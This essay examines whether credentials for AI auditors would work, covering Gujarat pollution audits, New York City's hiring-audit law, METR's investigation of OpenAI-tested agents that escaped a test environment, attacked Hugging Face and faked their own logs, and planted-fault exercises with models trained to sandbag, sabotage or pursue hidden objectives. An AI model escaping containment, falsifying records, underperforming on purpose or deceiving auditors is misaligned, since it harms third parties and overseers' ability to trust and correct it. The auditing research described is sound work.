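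Suppose a false report earns an auditor $30,000 in repeat business, and losing their licence would cost them $200,000 in future profits. Lying is unprofitable if the chance of losing the licence is above 15%. If a regulator repeats one audit in five and always removes auditors who lied, the expected penalty is $40,000, which is more than the auditor gains by lying. If it repeats one in 100, the expected penalty is only $2,000.

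The threat of decertification can achieve little without checks. Under Gujarat's old system, the regulator could decertify auditors for inaccurate reports, yet false reports were common. Auditors were also paid more under the new system, so they may have been more afraid of losing future work. This is one argument for letting a credential restrict entry a little, because auditors who earn good profits have more to lose. But clients would pay higher fees, and without checks they might get nothing in return.

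Losing a voluntary certificate is a weaker threat than losing a licence, because the auditor can keep working. If losing the certificate costs only $40,000, the chance of losing it has to exceed 75% to deter the same lie. A regulator may also hesitate to remove an auditor's licence if only a dozen people in the country can do the work. Enforcement can weaken even in accounting, where American regulators have brought substantially fewer misconduct cases against auditors under the Trump administration, according to Bloomberg Government's *Investors Give Courts Fresh Look in Bid to Hold Auditors Liable*.

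A personal licence could help an honest employee resist pressure from a manager who wants to keep a client, because the employee can refuse to risk a career over one report. But if only individuals lose their credentials, an audit firm could replace the person who got caught and keep the profits, so the firm needs to face a penalty as well.

Reputation gives auditors some incentive to be accurate even without a regulator. In related research, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors in Gujarat with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. But so many reports were false that this reward was probably too small to motivate most auditors.

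California's AB 1405 prohibits some conflicts of interest but still lets clients choose and pay their auditors. A state could go further by assigning each developer an auditor, paid from a fund that developers contribute to. Auditors need time to learn how a developer's systems work, so assigning one for several years might be better than assigning a new one every year. Duflo and colleagues raise this possibility for complex audits. The state could still replace some members of the audit team during that period, given Short and colleagues' finding about returning auditors.

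Assigning auditors would make a good credential more important. A developer that chooses its own auditor can interview candidates and look for the right expertise, even if it sometimes prefers leniency. A state that assigns auditors at random needs to know everyone on its list can audit competently. Gujarat could draw on certified teams who knew how to measure pollution, but no state yet has a comparable list of people who have shown they can find faults in AI models.

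## Surveys and case studies of AI auditing

Many people who audit AI want their field to have formal credentials, but they disagree about what a credential should test and who should award it. *Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) cites several works that called for clear standards, published audits and some form of accreditation, including *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini. New York City's law on hiring software took effect in 2023 without any accreditation of auditors, so its results help show which problems a credential might have prevented.

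### What practitioners want from a credential

Nearly all the people Groves and colleagues interviewed for *Going pro?* in late 2024 and early 2025 thought some form of certification or accreditation would help. This is weak evidence of support across the field, because the researchers deliberately included organisations that sell training and certificates. The interviewees they thank by name include IAPP and the heads of ForHumanity and BABL AI. When discussing who should certify auditors, many interviewees suggested their own organisation.

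Groves and colleagues concluded that the field first has to agree on what the job covers, which skills it requires and what auditors should do in practice. Interviewees generally wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to back any certificate. Two added that regulators should be able to act against certified people who break professional norms.

Certification could also fail because the best auditors ignore it. One interviewee said that many people with deep expertise "don't need another certification". If they stay away, most certificate holders will be newcomers. Suppose a field has 40 experienced auditors who each find 60% of faults and 60 newcomers who each find 30%. If 5 experienced auditors and 45 newcomers get certified, certificate holders will find 33% of faults on average and the other auditors will find 51%. Even if the certification course raised each holder's rate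 by five percentage points, a client who insisted on a certificate would still usually get a worse auditor.

It is also hard to decide how broad a certificate should be. A broad one stays valid for longer as AI changes but shows little about what its holder can do. It might also do harm, because someone with a general certificate could take on an audit in finance or healthcare without knowing that sector's rules and declare an unsafe system safe. Groves and colleagues recommend separate tracks instead, and one interviewee suggested technical testing, risk management and law. A client could then check that a team covered all three. But each track would have fewer candidates to share the cost of a good exam.

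Interviewees disagreed about whether to set standards early. Some thought that even imperfect standards would give the field momentum, while others feared that bad ones would turn audits into a symbolic exercise and damage the profession's credibility. Groves and colleagues think that a lack of definitive evidence should not delay the work, as long as the rules can change as evidence arrives. That is reasonable for voluntary training but riskier for anything a legislature might make compulsory, since American states have seldom repealed licensing requirements.

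### New York City's auditors

Local Law 144 requires an "independent auditor" but doesn't specify any qualifications, so auditors had to decide for themselves what made them fit for the work. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 experts and practitioners involved with the law between July 2023 and January 2024. Auditors cited backgrounds in social statistics, software engineering, human resources and occupational psychology as their qualifications. Some auditors who had published reports declined to take part, possibly because they had more to hide or were busier than those who agreed.

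The interviewees did not agree on what an auditor is. Some prepared clients for audits, some carried them out, some advised clients on how to fix what they found, and some certified that somebody else had done the audit properly. Two refused to call themselves auditors because they gave advice, which they thought an independent auditor must not do, but others saw no conflict. Some employers had asked another department of their own company to do the audit, which the city's rule forbids.

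The code of conduct that usually comes with a professional credential might settle this argument, though an exam would not. American law bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. No such rule exists for hiring audits, where several firms found advice more profitable than auditing.

Auditors found the calculations easy but had trouble getting the data. The law puts obligations on employers, but software vendors often hold the records, and they worried about revealing trade secrets or sensitive information. One auditor described having to be "kind of aggressive" with a vendor. Some clients had never recorded applicants' race or sex and concluded that their tool could not be biased. Auditors also reported that people in the industry guessed race and sex from names, which the city prohibits. One client with no data on sex assumed that half its applicants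 were women because about half of Americans are.

According to one auditor, the city's guidance included almost nothing about how to choose a sample, so anyone acting in bad faith could pick rows of data that would give "stellar results".

### Errors in the published audits

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits by 11 auditors in 44 reports. These reports are better evidence than interviews because they show what auditors did rather than what they remember or choose to admit.

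Some of the mistakes look like incompetence. In some tables, the selection rate for a group did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. In 54% of audits, at least one impact ratio was above 1, which should be impossible when the comparison is the group with the highest selection rate. Not all of these ratios are careless errors, because auditors disagreed about whether a very small group could serve as the comparison.

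Readers could learn nothing about the tool from other audits. Auditors may use test data when an employer has too few real records, and at least one set of test data consisted of scores from a random number generator. Random scores produce roughly equal results for men and women, however biased the tool is.

The most common weakness was one that the law allows. In 83% of audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing, and in several audits the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If *x* applicants have no recorded group, the true selection rate for any one group lies between

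selected ÷ (applied + *x*) and (selected + *x*) ÷ (applied + *x*)

The lower limit assumes that all the missing people belonged to the group and the tool rejected them, and the upper limit that it selected them all.

In the city's worked example, which left out 250 applicants, the impact ratio of 0.979 for women could be anywhere from 0.81 to 1.17. The ratio of 0.789 for Native American women could be anywhere from 0.05 to 1.84, so it is close to meaningless.

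These limits are extreme because they assume that all 250 missing people belong to one group, which is unlikely. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Gerchick and colleagues found that 70% of the ratios they could check could fall below 0.8 under the extreme assumption, compared with 28% if the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others. An auditor who understood this would publish the range next to the ratio, although the city requires only the number of people left out.

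Several auditors, vendors and employers nevertheless made broad claims. One auditor reported that tools had "passed" its standards even where data were missing for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it failed a tool. Employers may have stopped using tools that failed, or kept those reports private, but readers cannot tell this auditor from one that passes every tool.

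Gerchick and colleagues have published their data, so a researcher could run a quick first test of credentials by counting the visible errors in each audit and checking whether auditors with certified staff made fewer. BABL AI, which trains and certifies auditors, produced 16% of the reports. With only 11 auditors, the result would be suggestive at best, and the test would miss any errors that don't show in the reports.

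### Employers who published nothing

For *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would. They found audit reports from only 18 employers and the legally required notices to applicants from only 13.

Outsiders cannot tell how many of the others broke the law. The law covers only software that "substantially" assists or replaces human decisions, and each employer judges whether its own software does. Two companies could use the same tool and reach different answers because one gives the tool's score more weight. An employer might also have no such tool, be waiting for an auditor, or have decided that publishing a bad result was riskier than a fine of $500 to $1,500 a day. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that comply but not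 those that don't.

This choice also skews which audits are published. Nearly all the ratios Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8, perhaps because employers with worse results decided that the law did not apply to them. An auditor's published results could therefore look excellent for reasons unrelated to the auditor.

The city relied on complaints to enforce the law, and Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints when they published. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the reasons included poor handling of complaints and inaccurate reviews of whether employers had complied, so the people checking compliance may have needed training as much as the auditors did.

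### Which failures a credential would have prevented

| Problem in New York City | Would an auditor credential have helped? |
|---|---|
| Employers decided that the law did not cover them | No |
| The city missed violations | No |
| Vendors withheld data | Only if the law gave credential holders a right to it |
| Applicants' race or sex was unknown | A little, if auditors learned to report the uncertainty |
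| An employer's own staff did the audit | Yes, if the issuer required independence |
| Rates did not match the counts | Probably |
| Random numbers replaced real scores | Probably, if it could cost auditors the credential |

The problems at the bottom of the table are real but smaller. A perfect exam for auditors might have prevented every error in the reports that 18 employers published, but job applicants would have learned nothing more about the other 373 employers. If the exam had made audits more expensive, a few more employers might have decided that the law didn't cover their software.

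The best argument for a credential in New York is that it could help auditors get access to data. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues recommend that future laws make this easier for certified auditors. A vendor has less reason to withhold its records from someone who has accepted a duty of confidentiality, and could lose a livelihood by breaking it, than from a stranger. The credential would then help even if it measured skill badly, because the vendor would be trusting the auditor's discretion, but the public would still be relying on the auditor's competence.

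### The Hugging Face investigation

Research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and Apollo Research do much of the outside testing of the most advanced models. Their largest public case so far began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes two accounts that appeared on August 26, a 37-page report by OpenAI and a 91-page outside analysis.

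Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, carried out the outside investigation with Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) states that METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

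The investigators had to explain how about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated, and why about 700 of them joined the attack. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and thought, many of them millions of words long. Nobody could read all this in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents.

One of those agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the attackers, and METR could not rule out that the investigators' agents had lied. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) also points out that OpenAI supplied the credits for this inquiry into its own agents. A year earlier, Groves and colleagues had asked whether AI systems that evaluate other AI systems should be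 certified, and by whom. A personal credential would have covered the three investigators but not the agents that did most of their reading.

Some of the work called for ordinary audit skills. On the first visit, OpenAI provided records it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators pointed out gaps in this evidence, and OpenAI later gave them a much broader set. To check whether that set was complete, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. A financial auditor would recognise this method, which supports ISACA's view that audit experience is useful in AI. But that auditor would probably have struggled to work out why an agent believed a hidden scorer was reading its records.

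### Terms that OpenAI set

Even very skilled investigators could answer only the seven questions that OpenAI had agreed to, which covered dates that OpenAI chose. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach and the company's plans to prevent another. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of these terms. METR states that no removal was important to the conclusions, except where the report says so.

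METR also admits that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and editing choices, though they stand by their conclusions. Refusing a fee does not remove this pressure, because a group that depends on voluntary access still needs developers to invite it in.

A commenter on the version of the report posted to LessWrong, an online forum, blamed OpenAI for "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the powers of the NTSB, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and wanted the law to grant them if companies would not agree. Those powers would help the next investigation more than a certificate would. METR had to negotiate its terms with the company it was investigating, so the standard terms that Brundage and colleagues proposed in January 2026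 would also have helped.

The case shows that three people without a state credential can produce a detailed account in about four weeks, but not that such groups usually do good work. OpenAI invited people with a strong reputation when it badly needed to be believed. A less well-known group might have received less data or asked worse questions.

### Whether credential rules would admit research groups

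California's register would probably admit METR, but it would not have applied to this investigation, which was not an audit of controls that state law requires. If METR did such an audit, it would have to file the forms and pay the fee of $15,000 a year. That is small next to $400,000 of computing, but a group that takes no money from developers cannot pass it on to them. The duty to keep evidence for ten years could be harder to meet, since investigators who study secret records at a developer's offices may not be allowed to take them away. The state could let the developer store a sealed copy instead.

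The state's voluntary designation for expert organisations suits these groups better, because an applicant could submit a report like METR's as proof of expertise. An agency would learn more from such a report than from a list of certificates.

Rules based on accounting would be much harder on them. ISACA's entry requirements, for example, would exclude most AI researchers. The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, may already be an example. One of Groves and colleagues' interviewees said its audit requirements were so demanding that the market had largely gone to the four biggest accounting and consulting firms. This is one person's view, and that person may compete with those firms. In New York, by contrast, the management consulting firms that sold audits under other laws were not doing hiring audits at the time of the study, possibly because the work paid too little.

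It would be better to test teams than to require the same credential of every member. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team. This seems too strict, since people can often check work they could not have done themselves, and three people accomplished a good deal at OpenAI. But if Chiodo is even partly right, no exam for individuals could cover the whole job.

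Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people more than to documents, and METR's investigators found it helpful to question nine OpenAI researchers. But close contact can make auditors less independent. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and the law professor Lilian Edwards called this "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Anthropic went ahead the next month with six people from METR. A credential could require its holders to move on after a year or two, as some rules for financial auditors do, but there may be too few qualified people to replace them.

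An exam would also have to cover problems that nobody has solved. Krywko reports that in August 2026 the research group Transluce found that models behave slightly differently depending on who they identify as the user, and tend to be more cautious with employees of AI companies. Newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have identified the user. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, said the field does not know how to solve this. An examiner could test whether candidates know about the problem but could not yet mark a solution as correct.

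In real investigations, also, nobody can say how much the investigators missed. METR's AI agents searched the records for places where the attackers had faked parts of their own logs, and found 96. The investigators then found several more that the search had missed, including some by the agent that had started the main message board. A second, independent search would give a rough estimate of the total. If it found 50 cases and 40 of them were among the original 96, the estimate would be about 96 × 50 ÷ 40, or 120. But this assumes that every case is equally easy to find. Both searches would probably miss the best-hidden fakes, so the estimate would be too low, and no one could calculate by how much from the records alone.

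## Testing auditors on AI systems with planted faults

METR's investigators could not tell how many faked logs they had missed, because nobody knew how many there were. A researcher who plants the faults can give auditors a mix of faulty and clean systems, then count the faults they find, miss and wrongly report. Several research groups have run exercises like this since 2025 to test audit methods, and an examiner could test individual auditors in the same way.

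### Exercises with human auditors

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known exercise. The researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, doing whatever it believed would earn high scores from the software that rates answers during training, even where that software was wrong. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with the model. The three that succeeded could inspect the model's internal workings and search its training data, while the fourth, which failed, could only exchange messages with it.

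The fourth team may have been as skilled as the others, so an exam would have to give all candidates the same access. Someone who passed with full access might also find much less when a client only lets them talk to the model.

Auditors can also fail by raising false alarms. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave a team five models, two of which other researchers had trained to underperform on tests. After 160 person-hours, the team had classified only one model correctly. It missed one of the two underperforming models and flagged all three clean ones. Random guessing would have classified two or three correctly on average. Taylor and colleagues warn that results from one team and five models cannot show how often auditors succeed in general.

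An Anthropic researcher did much better in an easier exercise, described in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026). The exercise used three models trained to sabotage the company's work, but not to hide it, and two benign models. The researcher worked with an AI agent that had already tested the models, and correctly classified all five within two hours. The agent's report and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The researcher caught the other two by reading some of the agent's test conversations.

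This researcher does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, so a typical auditor might do worse. None of the three exercises compared people with and without a credential.

### AI agents as auditors

People cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer, and there are too few experts to run each exercise many times. AI agents, however, can start afresh as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a single agent solved Marks and colleagues' exercise 13% of the time. When many agents worked in parallel and software combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. These figures may be too high, because the researchers also used the exercise while developing the agents.

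In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These included flattering users, inventing citations and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. An AI agent identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time by chatting with the model, and 58% of the time with its best tool, which used a second AI model to write a wide variety of prompts. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so the strongest models available now would probably do better.

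Some behaviours were much easier to find than others. By chatting, the agent identified a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17 of 64. An exam made up mostly of easy faults would make weak auditors look good.

The agents also misjudged evidence they already had. One model became steadily more enthusiastic as a conversation went on. Summaries of its conversations described this directly, but agents mistook it for flattery and reported that instead.

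AuditBench would need changes before it could serve as an exam. The agent could make ten guesses about each model and succeeded if any one of them was right, but an auditor who reported one real fault and nine false ones would be of little use to a client. Every model also had a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark didn't test whether the agent would report faults in a model that had none.

Examiners also need to check that a planted fault really appears, or they could penalise candidates for missing one that hardly exists. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models built on a small base model. Only seven showed their planted behaviour in more than half of their responses to prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the base model did.

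### Scoring two candidates

Suppose an exam has ten AI systems, six with a planted fault and four without. Candidate A finds five faults and raises no false alarms. Candidate B flags all ten systems.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| False alarms on clean systems | 0 of 4 (0%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Systems classified correctly | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
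| Faults found minus false alarms, in percentage points | 83 | 0 |

If the examiner counted only the faults found, B would rank first. The last row is a better measure, because anyone who flags systems without looking at them will score about zero on average, however many they flag. B's reports would be even less reliable in practice. If only 5% of real systems had a serious fault, 95% of B's warnings would be false.

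B contributes nothing, because B rejects every system and a regulator could do that without paying an auditor. A regulator who fears a catastrophe might still prefer B to A. If missing a fault does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, A's one miss does five times as much harm as B's four false alarms.

An examiner can rule out B's strategy by asking candidates to describe each fault and support it with evidence. Taylor and colleagues used similar rules. To win, the auditors had to be at least 90% confident that each faulty model was faulty and no more than 50% confident that any clean one was. A referee also graded how clearly they presented their evidence.

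Examiners can plant faults in data or records as well as in models. To test people who audit hiring systems, an examiner could create a spreadsheet in which most applicants with missing data come from one group. To test people who audit a developer's processes, the examiner could prepare records in which one required safety test never took place. These exercises would be cheap to produce and would cover much of the work that holders of ISACA's certification are likely to do.

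### What ten systems can show

Candidate A's result leaves A's skill very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the share of such faults that A would find in the long run is 36% to almost 100%, and the interval for A's false alarm rate is 0% to 60%.

Suppose an exam has six planted faults and candidates pass if they find at least five. Someone who finds 80% of faults on average would pass 66% of the time, and someone who finds 50% would pass 11% of the time. The exam would therefore fail about a third of the good auditors, which would be hard to defend if auditors had to pass it to work.

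Buyers could still learn a lot from such an exam. A good auditor is six times as likely to pass as a mediocre one, so if 30% of candidates are good, 72% of those who pass will be good. That is close to the 77% for the more accurate exam in the earlier example. A short exam might therefore be good enough for a voluntary certificate but too unreliable for a licence.

More systems would give a more precise result. If A found 50 of 60 faults, the interval would narrow to between about 71% and 92%. But Taylor and colleagues' team spent 32 person-hours on each model, and at that pace an exam with 60 faulty and 40 clean systems would take 3,200 person-hours. At the Anthropic researcher's pace it would take 40 hours, though those faults were easier to find and an AI agent had done much of the work in advance. An issuer could instead give each auditor ten new systems a year and publish a running total.

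Ten systems would be enough to evaluate a credential, because a researcher can pool results from many people. Suppose 50 credential holders and 50 similar people without the credential each look for six faults. If individual auditors' success rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the study would have about an 85% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the groups.

### What medical laboratories do

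American medical laboratories already have to pass tests of this kind, known as proficiency tests. An organiser sends them samples without disclosing the contents and compares their results with the right answers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Proficiency Testing by Specialty and Subspecialty*, a laboratory generally needs a score of at least 80%. If it scores lower, it must train its staff and correct the problem. If it fails two tests in a row, or two out of three, its performance counts as unsuccessful.

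Laboratories usually know which samples are tests, so they can take extra care. *A novel proficiency test to assess the animal diagnostic investigation process* describes laboratories that measure ordinary samples once but measure a test sample several times and report the average. There are also anecdotal reports of laboratories stopping other work to concentrate on the test.

A laboratory can look more accurate in a test than it usually is by averaging several measurements. Suppose its measurements have a random error with a standard deviation of 10%, and the organiser accepts any result within 10% of the true value. A single measurement would pass 68% of the time, while the average of four would pass 95% of the time. An audit firm could similarly improve its result by spending three times as long on a test system as on a client's.

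The rules are meant to prevent this. CMS, the federal agency that oversees the programme, requires laboratories to test these samples in the same way, and the same number of times, as patients' specimens, and forbids sending them to another laboratory (*Proficiency Testing Program Requirements*). New York State's Wadsworth Center requires laboratories to rotate the samples among the staff who do the testing, so a laboratory cannot always give them to its best analyst. It also warns that a laboratory may lose its federal certificate if it discusses results with another before the deadline.

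A better solution is to test people without telling them. *Blind testing in firearms* cites research in which forensic analysts behaved differently when they knew they were being tested than in routine casework. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) describes how Houston's forensic laboratory prepares test cases that look like real ones and puts them into its normal workflow.

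A regulator could test auditors of hiring systems by asking an employer to give them a prepared set of applicant records as if they were real. A similar test would be much harder at a large AI developer, because auditors expect to interview staff and everyone in the industry knows which companies build the largest models. Repeating part of a real audit without warning, as engineers did in Gujarat, would be more practical at such a developer.

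### When test scores misrepresent routine work

Even honest test results can mislead if the test is easier than the job. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets to decide whether the same gun fired them, and courts once treated their training and experience as evidence of accuracy. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, write that it is now widely accepted that credentials alone do not predict performance well enough.

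Firearms examiners generally made errors on 1% or less of the questions in the main commercial proficiency test, and lawyers often cited these rates in court. In 2023, the company that runs the test sent out a harder set. None of the four bullets that examiners had to identify came from the suspect gun, but on the three difficult ones, 19% of answers wrongly reported a match. Another 48% were "inconclusive", so 37% of the definite answers were wrong. An AI audit exam should report uncertain answers separately, or candidates could protect their scores by answering "inconclusive" on hard cases.

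The president of the company that runs the test has acknowledged commercial pressure to make it easier. An AI certification body that depends on exam fees would face similar pressure. A regulator could require the body to publish how many candidates found each fault once it stops using a test system. Outsiders could then see whether the exam separated strong candidates from weak ones.

Scores also depend on which cases a candidate gets. *Scientific issues related to the cytology proficiency testing regulations* (Birdsong, Howell and colleagues, 2006) discusses the test for people who examine Pap smears for signs of cervical cancer. It cites a study in which three slides had the same correct answer, but 67% of participants gave that answer for one slide, 92% for another and 94% for the third. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), the first test had only ten slides and anyone who scored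 below 90% failed, so one unusually hard slide could greatly affect a candidate's result.

Birdsong and colleagues proposed trying out every slide on practitioners before using it in the test. They wrote on behalf of professional bodies whose members had to take the test, so they had an interest in criticising it, but the proposal is sensible. Examiners of AI auditors could first try new faults on AI agents, which is cheap, and then check the difficulty with a few human auditors.

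### Whether planted faults resemble real ones

An auditor may find planted faults because the researchers planted them clumsily. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) studied 33 models that researchers had trained for narrow purposes. An AI agent could often work out what a model had been trained for by comparing its internal activity before and after the training. The paper concluded that this training left artificially strong traces compared with realistic training. A candidate could therefore pass an audit test by learning to recognise test models.

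Systems with no planted faults may still have faults. A recently ended research programme on hidden faults, run by the US intelligence agencies, found that models often develop weaknesses without anyone planting them. For example, a model might learn to associate cows with grass because most of its training pictures show them together (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). An auditor who reported such a weakness would be right, but a marking scheme that recognised only planted faults would count it as a false alarm. Examiners should therefore investigate unexpected reports before deducting marks.

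The exam could also include faults that arose naturally. Developers sometimes find a serious problem in a model and fix it in the next version, and an examiner could use the old version if the problem had not become public. Such cases would be scarce, and they would over-represent the kinds of fault that somebody has already found.

A failing score would be useful even if every fault were artificial, because someone who cannot find an exaggerated fault will probably miss a subtle one. A pass is weaker evidence, and it should apply only to the type of system in the exam. Reese and colleagues report that methods that worked well on image recognition often failed on language and took significant work to adapt.

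### Keeping the cases secret

If enough candidates examine a test system, its planted fault will become known. If each candidate has a 2% chance of revealing the fault, the chance that it leaks after 100 candidates is 87%. If the examiner replaces each system after 20 candidates, the chance that a given system's fault leaks is 33%. Sheshadri and colleagues released AuditBench's models and training data to the public, so it is good for practice but unsuitable for a secret exam.

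The American programme kept its test models secret by never giving them to the teams. Teams submitted their detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran it on isolated machines with no internet connection. This works for an automated audit tool, but human auditors need to see how a model responds. They would have to work in a supervised environment, and they would still remember what they found.

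Replacing test systems costs money. The programme produced 19,264 models, about half with planted faults, and more than 28,000 others that were surplus or did not meet its accuracy standards. It could afford 2,664 small text classifiers for one round of tests, but only 24 large language models for another.

If a realistic test system cost $20,000 to build and 20 candidates used it before the examiner retired it, testing each candidate on ten systems would cost $10,000 per candidate, compared with at most $599 for ISACA's exam. That would be expensive for a freelancer but small next to the cost of a poor audit of a frontier model. A public body could pay for the systems and let several issuers use them. Retired systems could become free practice material for people who cannot afford a course.

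### Testing people or firms

Success at finding faults may depend as much on a team and its software as on any one person's skill. In Sheshadri and colleagues' study, a better tool raised the same AI agent's success rate by more than 22 percentage points. The Anthropic researcher might have found much less without an AI agent. If candidates bring their own tools, a high score could reflect their employer's good software, and they might lose much of that ability after changing jobs.

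Giving every candidate the same tools would make the comparison fairer, but the exam would be less like real work, and the tools would soon be out of date. Good tools also help only those who use them well. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent one particular tool, the agent didn't use it at all in two-thirds of its runs.

Testing firms instead of individual auditors would avoid some of these problems. Birdsong and colleagues wanted to test whole laboratories because people who examine slides often ask a colleague when they are unsure. AI auditors also work in teams, and a firm's score would reflect its software, its training and how well its staff check each other's work. A firm could spread the cost over many audits, and a regulator could keep testing it with new secret cases instead of relying on a single exam.

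A strong team can hide a weak member, and a firm could assign its best people to the test. The regulator should choose at random which of the firm's auditors take part, similar to New York's rule on rotating samples among laboratory staff. It should also retest the firm after a major change in its staff or tools. If an AI agent does most of the audit work, a new version of the agent could change the firm's results more than replacing half of its auditors would.
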